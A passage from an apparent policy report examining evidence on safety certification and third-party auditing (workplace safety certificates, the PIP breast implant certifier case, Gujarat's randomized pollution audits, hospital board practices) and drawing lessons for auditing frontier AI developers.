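Publishing results while keeping reviewers' notes private reduces the conflict between candour and public knowledge. The NRC publishes its own inspection findings and performance indicators for every reactor, so residents don't depend on INPO's ratings to learn that a plant is in trouble. In the chemical industry, compulsory emissions data exposed the weakness of Responsible Care, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. An industry that wants confidential reviews should therefore have to publish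 its accidents and near misses and give its regulator access to the reviews. If the NRC had acted on INPO's view of Peach Bottom in 1985, it might not have had to wait for someone to report that operators were sleeping.

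## Workplace safety certificates and injury rates

Injuries at work are common, and employers in many countries must report them to the government or an insurer. Researchers can therefore compare injury rates at thousands of certified and uncertified firms, which is not possible for nuclear plants or frontier AI developers. The certificates cover management systems, so these studies are the most direct test of whether auditing how a firm is run protects people.

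In most of the careful studies, injury rates fell further at certified firms than at similar uncertified ones. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on which injuries the researchers count. Certified workplaces in one large study already had almost all of their advantage two years before they got the certificate.

### What the certificates require

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing safety at work for almost two decades, until ISO 45001 replaced it in 2018. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published OHSAS 18001 in 1999, and a group of certifiers from 15 countries helped to develop it, according to *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019). So some of the companies that sold the audits also helped to write the standard.

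Both standards require a firm to look for hazards, assess the risks and choose controls, removing hazards where possible before relying on protective equipment. The firm must also train its staff, prepare for emergencies, investigate incidents, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. ISO 45001 gives workers a larger role and also covers hazards such as burnout and harassment, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022). ISO 45001 has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

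In a warehouse, an auditor might check that the risk assessment covers the loading bay, ask forklift drivers how they report a near miss, and find out whether the last collision led to any changes. Neither standard sets a maximum injury rate, so a firm with a high injury rate can keep its certificate if it investigates its accidents and corrects the faults it finds.

Canada's Certificate of Recognition (COR) is similar, but its auditors give each firm a score. COR began in Alberta's construction industry in the 1990s, and most provinces now have a version, usually run with the help of industry safety associations. The industry funds British Columbia's construction safety association through annual charges that the provincial insurer collects, according to BCCSA's *COR® Auditor Resource Guide* (2025).

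Its audit has a pass mark of 80% and covers 14 elements, including hazard assessment, training and accident investigation. The auditor checks that the firm's safety manual covers all 14, visits a sample of work sites and interviews a set number of people at each, according to BCCSA guidance. BCCSA's *COR FAQs* state that firms need at least six months of evidence that their system is working, and that large firms must hire a qualified outside auditor.

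In Alberta, a certificate lasts three years. An outside auditor does the first audit, and the firm audits itself in each of the next two years. A firm with ten or fewer employees can instead assess itself on a shorter form, which its safety association reviews.

Alberta firms have strong reasons to join the COR program. Certified firms can get up to 20% off their premiums for workers' compensation, the compulsory insurance against injuries at work, if their claims cost less than predicted. Large construction and oil companies also require COR from contractors that bid for their work. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) reports that certified firms employed 47% of Alberta's workforce by 2016.

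### Who gets certified

Ten certifiers gave Viswanathan and colleagues the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 OHSAS 18001 certifications of American workplaces, according to *The Future in Focus*, a podcast by the certifier LRQA. The researchers looked for these workplaces in the government's annual injury survey, which samples nearly 230,000 workplaces.

In BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, one of the researchers describes a study of roughly 300 certified workplaces. The team matched each with a similar workplace that had no certificate, and compared injuries over several years before and after certification. Relative to the comparison group, certified workplaces had 20% fewer cases of injury and illness. Cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work fell by 24%.

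Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek certificates. In an earlier version of the study, each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard within two years, and each case serious enough to keep someone off work with a 36% lower chance. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see, so Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, overstates the evidence when it reports these figures and concludes that the research "eliminates all doubt" about the value of certificates.

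Employers also fill in the survey themselves. David Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, told Congress that, by the government's estimate, the survey picks up only 40–70% of workplace injuries. This would distort the result only if certification changed how much a firm reported, and it could raise or lower reporting. A firm that has just introduced a system for recording incidents may report more of them, which would hide some of the benefit.

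In Spain, certificates were more common in dangerous industries. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues used a government survey of managers at 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had OHSAS 18001 certificates. Across 51 branches of the economy, the share of certified firms rose with the rate of serious accidents (correlation 0.62). This is compatible with the American result, because dangerous industries have more reason to seek certificates, while the safer firms within each industry may be the ones that get them. In construction, for example, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified firms.

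Across all industries the relationship was weak:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In the unadjusted comparison, only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. After adjusting for industry and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. The researchers suspect that many firms adopt the standard mainly for their image.

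The high figure for deaths may reflect very few cases. The researchers averaged the rates of individual firms, so one death at a firm with three employees counts as 333 per 1,000. The gap was widest in the industry group that includes mining. That group had about 170 certified firms, so little more than one such death could have produced their average.

The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether accidents fell after certification. A third of the farming and fishing businesses counted as certified, which seems high for a voluntary standard. Some managers may have confused certification with the safety checks that Spanish law requires.

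*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001* compared workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before they were certified, and their risk was 15% lower at the three-year follow-up. The gap barely changed, which weakens the case that certification reduces severe accidents.

The adopters may have been safer all along, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit. The first explanation seems more likely, because the preparations would have had to take effect more than two years before the audit, and BCCSA tells builders that getting ready for COR can take up to 18 months. But the American researchers also looked at earlier years and still found that injuries fell faster after certification, so the two studies conflict.

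Smaller studies have had mixed results. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found better safety after certification at 211 American manufacturers, while a study of six Iranian companies found no significant effect.

### The Canadian evaluations

In the largest of these studies, McLeod and colleagues followed 14,377 certified and 11,338 uncertified firms in Alberta between 2000 and 2015. They matched the firms by industry, size, premium rate and year, then compared them using difference-in-differences. The rate of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off work beyond the day of the accident, fell 14% further at certified firms (95% confidence interval 12% to 17%). Without matching, the estimate was 21%, so a third of the apparent benefit came from comparing different kinds of firms.

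The researchers also counted disabling injuries, a broader category that includes injuries after which the worker kept working on modified duties. The difference for these was only 3%, which could be due to chance.

Certification reduced lost-time injuries by 25% in manufacturing and 9% in construction, but had no measurable effect in oil and gas. The researchers suggest that the effect was larger in manufacturing because factories change little during the year, so what an auditor sees in one week is a fair guide to the rest. In oil and gas, some of the firms without COR may have held other safety certificates, which would make COR look ineffective even if certification worked.

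McLeod and Macpherson later published the main estimates in a journal article, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (2024). They concluded that COR can be effective, depending on the industry, the period and the type of audit. The article covers the same firms and years, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The same research group evaluated COR in three other provinces. In British Columbia, the combined rate of disability claims and deaths fell 12% further at certified firms between 2003 and 2016, according to ConstructConnect, a construction news service. In Saskatchewan, the benefit came mainly from firms certified by the construction industry's safety association.

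Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones between 2009 and 2020. Their rate ratios compare the change at certified firms with the change at uncertified ones. A ratio of 1.00 means no difference.

| Type of injury | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 0.72 | 0.63–0.84 |
| High-impact (more serious) | 0.80 | 0.66–0.97 |
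| Without lost time | 1.00 | 0.92–1.08 |

The lost-time rate fell 28% further at certified firms. The researchers found no effect outside construction or in small firms, and warned that even the result for construction might reflect selection. IHSA, the safety association that runs COR in Ontario, paid for the research. Its *28% safer workplaces with COR®* leaves out the researchers' caveats and presents certification as a guaranteed way to make a workplace safer.

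A bigger percentage reduction doesn't necessarily mean that Ontario's programme prevents more injuries. McLeod told ConstructConnect that Ontario's builders had lower injury rates than those in western Canada to begin with, so a similar reduction is a larger share of the total. For example, preventing 0.3 injuries per 100 workers is a 30% reduction for a firm that starts at 1.0, but 10% for one that starts at 3.0.

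Ontario's workers' compensation board started another voluntary programme, Health and Safety Excellence, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months and found limited evidence of an overall benefit. With Covid-19 claims excluded, lost-time injuries fell 19% further at participating manufacturers, and 8% further at larger participating firms, than at similar firms outside the programme. The study found no clear reduction in injuries in construction, the one Ontario industry where COR seemed to work.

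Shifting results like these are a reason to distrust the figures for individual industries, because when researchers test many groups, some will show an effect by chance. The study also found a 9% reduction among firms that had progressed through the programme, but these may have been the firms that took safety most seriously.

McLeod has become more confident about COR. After his first study in British Columbia, he said that the audits could identify safer firms but that he would need a different study design to show whether COR drove the change, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*. In their 2018 report on Alberta, his team still urged caution about cause and effect. When he presented the Ontario results, he said that COR "leads to safer workplaces" in most contexts. The later studies matched firms more carefully,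 which justifies some of this confidence, but they all still compare firms that chose certification with firms that did not.

### Fewer accidents or lighter duties

Lost-time injuries can fall even if the number of accidents doesn't. Suppose a firm has 100 injuries a year, of which 60 keep the worker at home and 40 lead to modified duties. After certification, its managers find desk work for eight people who would otherwise have gone home. Lost-time injuries fall by 13%, to 52, but the firm still has 100 injuries.

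Something like this probably happened in Alberta. The table shows how injury rates changed at certified firms compared with similar uncertified ones.

| Type of injury | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | −12% | −12% | −21% |
| Modified duties without lost time | +47% | +28% | −2% |
| All disabling injuries | +4% | −2% | −13% |

In the first five years, certified firms had fewer lost-time injuries but many more that led to modified duties, and the total did not fall. One possible explanation is that firms gave injured workers lighter jobs instead of time off. Some workers may have been better off as a result, but this would reflect better management of injuries rather than prevention. McLeod and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that certification made some injuries less severe.

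Alberta's discount depended on the cost of claims, so firms had a financial reason to find lighter work for injured people. Some COR programmes also pay rebates directly to firms that help injured employees return to work. Until 2012, certified firms in British Columbia could earn an extra certificate for doing so. The extra certificate encouraged firms to offer modified work, but their injured workers didn't return any sooner than those at firms with only the ordinary certificate, according to the Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, a research group McLeod helps to lead.

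The same discount could give managers a reason to discourage claims. McLeod and colleagues note that under-reporting would exaggerate the benefit only if firms hid more injuries while certified than before. This is possible because firms become eligible for the discount when they are certified. The studies contain no direct evidence that this happened, but they could not have detected it because they rely on insurance claims.

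Ontario's results don't rule out a shift to lighter duties either. Injuries without lost time neither rose nor fell relative to those at uncertified firms, but the study could have missed such a shift. If these injuries were four times as common as lost-time injuries, moving 28% of the lost-time injuries into this category would increase it by only 7%, which is within the study's margin of error.

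There is better evidence that certified firms also prevented some injuries. In Alberta, total disabling injuries fell by 13% in the last five years, and moving cases between disabling categories cannot reduce the total. Serious injuries, which are harder to hide or to manage with a week of desk work, fell by 11% in British Columbia and 20% in Ontario. In the United States, cases with restricted work or a job transfer fell by 24%, whereas moving more injured workers to lighter duties should have increased them.

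### What audit scores predict

If COR auditors measure safety well, firms with higher scores should have fewer injuries. McLeod and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 certified firms in Alberta between 2006 and 2015, adjusting for industry, size and premium rate. The table shows how much higher or lower lost-time injury rates were than at firms that scored 100%.

| Audit score | All certified firms | Firms with a full audit | Small firms that assessed themselves |
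|---|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | +2% | +16% | −12% |
| 90–94% | +15% | +30% | −8% |
| 85–89% | +16% | +28% | +3% |
| 80–84% | +29% | +43% | −12% |

Among firms with a full audit, those that barely passed had 43% more lost-time injuries than those with a perfect score. The other differences in that column are in the same direction but could be due to chance. A high score may therefore help customers choose a contractor. But careful firms probably both score well and have fewer accidents, so raising a firm's score won't necessarily prevent injuries.

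Self-assessment scores did not predict injuries. Almost half of the small-employer assessments received 100%, so the scores could hardly distinguish good firms from bad ones. The small-employer certificate also had little or no effect on injury rates overall.

Size might be the problem, since small firms have less money and expertise to spend on safety, but the results from Saskatchewan suggest that the kind of audit matters too. According to the Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, the benefit there came mainly from firms with fewer than 20 workers that had gone through the standard audit. The programmes presumably allow self-assessment because it is cheap, but neither province's results give a buyer much reason to trust it.

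In British Columbia's construction industry, six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference in injuries between high-scoring and low-scoring firms, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). McLeod, Yousefi and Jones examined the same audit in 2020, and McLeod and Jones updated the work in 2023. The strongest predictors included hazard assessment and control, training and communication, and incident investigation and reporting. The researchers also identified 21 narrower items that together best predicted injuries.

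The published summaries do not list management commitment among the strongest predictors, but the list is incomplete. Even if it is not one of them, managers' attitudes may still matter. Scores for some elements hardly varied, and an element on which nearly every firm scores well can't explain why some firms have more injuries. Auditors may find it easy to confirm that a chief executive has signed a safety policy, but much harder to tell whether she would stop a job that was running late. An auditor of an AI developer would face the same difficulty, and might learn more from how the company investigated its last ten incidents.

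One of these elements alone may achieve little. Pennsylvania certifies workplace safety committees, in which managers and workers discuss hazards. McLeod and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Liu, Burns and colleagues that used matching and difference-in-differences and found no reduction in injuries at firms that joined the programme. Injury rates at those firms rose relative to those of other firms.

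Scores from Ontario's Workwell audits, which covered 122 items in 17 areas, generally did not predict firms' later injury claims, according to *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data*. Yet the audit passed the usual tests of internal consistency. Firms that did well on one question about training, for example, tended to do well on the others. Consistent answers show that the questions in each area measure the same thing, which may have little to do with accidents. Designers of an audit score for AI developers will be able to check its consistency long before they have enough data to check whether it predicts harm.

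### Inspections chosen by lottery

Government inspections allow a cleaner test because a regulator can choose workplaces at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, examines random inspections by California's safety agency in dangerous industries. Toffel and Johnson later worked on the American study of OHSAS 18001.

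Three researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses.

The 9.4% estimate is smaller than the 20% for OHSAS 18001, but it is more credible because the firms did not choose to be inspected. It also applies to a different group, since random inspections reach firms that would never spend months preparing for a certification audit. Inspectors, unlike certifiers, can also fine a firm and order it to fix a hazard.

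These results support inspecting every firm and offering certificates to those willing to do more. Nobody has shown that a certificate can replace a visit from an inspector with legal powers, so the results do not support exempting certified firms from inspection.

Researchers could also use a lottery to test certification. A provincial insurer could offer to pay for the audits of some interested firms, chosen at random, and ask the rest to wait three years. If it then compared serious injuries between the two groups, including firms that dropped out, a selection effect could not explain any difference.

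## Certifiers paid by the firms they check

Most certified firms choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Rules that stop certifiers from selling advice to their clients don't remove this conflict, because the auditor still risks losing the audit fee. Boeing's authorised representatives had a stronger conflict because they worked for the company applying for certification.

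A French breast implant fraud shows how much a certifier can miss when it checks only what it has to, but not how much its fee contributed to the failure. An experiment in India is better evidence about the effect of payment, because researchers randomly chose about half of a group of factories and changed how their pollution auditors were hired and paid.

### What the certifier of PIP's implants had to check

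In the EU, national authorities inspect medicine factories, but private companies called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. A manufacturer can choose any notified body that an EU government has designated for the job. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

Under a 1993 directive, TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design file, which described the implant and how PIP made it, and inspect the factory to check its quality system. At least one member of the inspection team needed experience of the technology. After granting the certificate, TÜV Rheinland had to return periodically to confirm that PIP still followed the approved system. The directive also let it decide whether to arrive unannounced, order tests or demand any information it needed.

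PIP's approved design used medical gel from the supplier Nusil. To save money, PIP filled many of its implants with its own gel, made from industrial silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. TÜV Rheinland never looked at the firm's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the auditors, and in 2013 a French court sentenced him to four years in prison.

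Purchase records would have been harder to hide than barrels. Suppose a factory uses 30 tonnes of gel to make 100,000 implants of 300 grams each. If it bought only ten tonnes from its one approved supplier, two thirds of the gel came from elsewhere. An auditor with the year's invoices and production totals could work this out in minutes.

The French regulator exposed the fraud when it inspected PIP in March 2010. By then the implants were rupturing unusually often, and hundreds of thousands of women had received them. The government advised women in France to have theirs removed as a precaution.

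A certifier that competes for clients has little reason to order tests that the law leaves optional and that its competitors may not require. Still, nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud or was lenient with PIP to keep its business.

### Who owed the patients anything

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The German appeal judges rejected her claim. They held that the contract between PIP and its certifier was not meant to protect patients, and that regular, announced visits were enough when nothing had aroused suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required.

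According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But it had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determines when a careless certifier must compensate them.

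This left a gap, because in PIP's case much of the evidence was in records that nobody had to examine. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment raised more questions than it answered. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

French courts took ten years to reach the opposite result. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The court also held liable the French company in the same group that had carried out checks at the factory, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) notes. TÜV Rheinland paid €5.8 million in advance compensation to about 1,700 women. In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV Rheinland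 had done nothing wrong, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and the women faced having to repay the money.

France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in October 2018. It found that vigilance is "an obligation" (Medical Xpress, 2018). According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it bought far too little Nusil gel for the number of implants it sold.

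In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable. The judges pointed to the "obvious discrepancy" between gel purchases and implants, and awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). That comes to at least €39 million. Three months later the Paris appeal court also found TÜV Rheinland liable. The company's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Paris judges had rejected a large part of the claims and that their decision contradicted both the EU court and a ruling in Versailles.

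On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) quashed part of the Aix judgment, and in a separate ruling it quashed part of the Paris one. But it upheld the central finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of checking, prudence and vigilance, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that finding as definitive.

The threat of such damages gives certifiers a reason to check more carefully, even when the client pays them. But this threat was distant and uncertain, because the final ruling came 13 years after the fraud was exposed and courts in neighbouring countries ruled in opposite ways on much the same facts.

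### What the 2017 regulation changed

Two months after the Schmitt judgment, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It made several previously optional steps mandatory. A notified body must audit a manufacturer at least once a year. It must also arrive unannounced and test a sample of devices at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

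Matching quantities is probably the most useful change for catching another PIP, because it does not depend on surprise. The minimum for unannounced visits is low, and would have required only two in the decade when TÜV Rheinland audited PIP, had it applied throughout.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The stricter rules also required more auditors than Europe had. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older medical devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because notified bodies could not assess them all in time.

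### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to have independent audits every year (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

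The system had safeguards that reformers often recommend. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

Auditors, factories and the regulator all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

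#### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the factories did not pay.
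- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same points in the factory, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges were not allowed to audit factories of this kind themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- In 2010, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

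Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories in the old system without warning the factories' auditors. The results for airborne particles at those factories were as follows.

| Particle reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

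The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat measurements didn't. If factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, both sets would have clustered there, so the auditors must have invented many of their figures. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very good one.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

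#### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. They used standard deviations to combine pollutants measured on different scales, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network that helped to run the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

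Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a record of violations.

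The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and many were still above the limit afterwards. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Accurate reports might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

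#### One package

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every factory under that system got all the parts together. The researchers had 473 factories, too few to test each part separately.

They also thought that some parts would not work without the others. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeat measurements would do less good if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid less than the tests cost would still have a reason to skip them.

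When accuracy bonuses began in 2010, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat measurements also seem to have worked. After colleges began checking factories in the old system, auditors who had just had a reading checked became more accurate there too.

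### The reform without the rechecks

The regulator's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and did not begin until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to factories at random across the state, and factories have paid a fixed price. But as of 2019, officials were only reading the audit reports, and nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official told 3ie that only the "practicable" suggestions had gone ahead. 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the lack of repeat measurements.

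So Gujarat adopted a different system from the one that worked in the experiment. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports an evaluation of the state-wide version, and the 80% and 28% figures don't apply to it. By the researchers' reasoning, it is vulnerable to bribery.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar audits but changed nothing. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, but also let auditors take assignments directly from the company responsible for a project. If companies can use these directly arranged audits to meet their legal duties, the exception could undo much of the random assignment requirement. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees and repeat audits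 of the riskiest sites.

### Training, familiarity and the paymaster

Who pays for an audit is one of several influences on what auditors report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories in international supply chains. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, and when one of them had audited the same factory before.

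These auditors were not assigned at random, and nobody repeated their audits. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have fixed its problems first, so the auditor may be right to report fewer. But the result for payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the result for repeat visits agrees with what Ball and colleagues found when FDA investigators returned to the same plant.

Training and general experience seem to help auditors find problems, while familiarity with a particular site seems to hinder them. Rotation therefore loses less expertise than its critics fear, because a scheme can keep specialists in the field while moving them between clients.

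### Ways to pay an auditor

A new certification scheme could use any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The firm chooses and pays its auditor, under rules on independence | The auditor still has to please the client |
| The firm pays a set fee and an outside body assigns the auditor | Audits cost more, and the auditor may not know the technology |
| Customers or investors pay | Each would rather let the others pay |
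| An insurer pays | It has little reason to prevent losses it doesn't cover |
| A regulator employs the auditors | It may lack the money and staff |

Independence rules are the cheapest option. For audits of frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, contracts to have standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. But under Gujarat's old system, auditors were rotated, had to be qualified and could be struck off, and they still made up readings. Brundage and colleagues seem to have doubts about such rules too, since they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

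Having customers pay for audits suits a supply chain in which a large retailer wants to know about its own suppliers. There is also some evidence for it from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. But the victims of an AI accident may not be the developer's customers, and they can't commission an audit beforehand.

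Insurers have a direct interest in avoiding accidents, and the nuclear industry's mutual insurer already uses INPO's ratings to set premiums. But that interest stops at the policy limit, so insurers have the least reason to worry about damage far beyond it, the kind people fear most from frontier AI.

A regulator's own inspectors don't need to win clients and can have legal powers, but it is hard to find enough of them. Gujarat's regulator needed private auditors because it was responsible for about 20,000 factories.

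Having an outside body assign auditors has the best experimental support. In Gujarat, the flat fee for an audit was 88% above the usual price, not counting the repeat measurements. That figure overstates the extra cost of honest auditing, though, because the old price often didn't pay for a real audit. Even an expensive audit would cost a frontier developer little compared with training a model.

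The loss of specialist knowledge is a more serious objection in AI. Few people can examine a frontier model competently, and a purely random draw might send an expert in information security to judge tests for biological weapons. Drawing at random only from auditors qualified for the job would avoid this, as long as there were several. If only two firms qualified, the developer would know that one of them was coming, but it still couldn't reward a lenient report with next year's contract.

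Repeat checks would be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a second auditor who interviews a developer's staff about safety culture will hear rehearsed answers. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that would oversee auditors, set standards subject to government approval, and have the power to revoke accreditation. It would need a way to tell which auditors were accurate. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. With a developer's cooperation, an overseer could remove a few approvals from a set of release records and count how many the auditor noticed were missing.

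## Board expertise and safety review in hospitals and banks

Even an independent auditor has to decide what to examine. Proposals for certifying AI developers usually include some mix of expert directors, a board safety committee, an independent risk officer and a review that can stop a release. Hospitals and banks have had versions of these for years. Researchers can compare them with outcomes because hospital deaths are common enough to count and stock markets react to a bank's risks every day.

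The evidence is mixed. Hospitals whose boards spend time on quality tend to give better care, and banks with powerful risk officers did better in the 2008 crisis. But banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before that crisis. A surgical checklist seemed to halve deaths in its first trial but made no clear difference when a whole Canadian province adopted it.

### Hospital boards that pay attention

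Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed more than 700 chairs of American hospital boards for *Hospital governance and the quality of care*. Fewer than half of the boards treated quality of care as one of their top two priorities, and few chairs reported any training in it. Kevin O'Reilly (2009) reported in *American Medical News* that only 44% of boards counted quality among their two main criteria for judging the chief executive.

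Hospitals whose boards put quality first scored better on national measures of care, according to HealthLeaders. The boards' interest may have improved the care. But the board of a well-funded, well-managed hospital can also give quality more attention than a board that has to discuss cash because its hospital faces bankruptcy. The board chairs also reported their own priorities, and they had more reason to name quality if their hospital had just scored well.

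A systematic review, *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, summarises a 2009 study in which chief executives and presidents of 490 American hospitals reported on specific board practices. The researchers compared the answers with 20 measures of whether patients got the recommended care and with a risk-adjusted mortality score.

| Board practice | Recommended care (with / without the practice) | Mortality score (with / without) |
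|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% / 80.2% | 6.2 / 7.9 |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% / 80.3% | 6.6 / 7.9 |
| Has a specific item on quality at its meetings | 83.2% / 78.5% | 6.5 / 8.6 |
| Ties executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 83.1% / 80.4% | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Receives reports on corrective action after adverse events | 82.5% / 81.8% | 7.0 / 6.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant except those for reports on corrective action. Hospitals with a quality committee had a mortality score about a fifth lower than hospitals without one. But boards that do one of these things probably do several, so the other practices may have contributed to the lower score.

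The largest gap in the table is for putting quality on the board's agenda, which is also the easiest practice to copy. If a certifier required it, nearly every hospital would do it by the next meeting, and auditors could no longer use it to identify which boards cared about quality.

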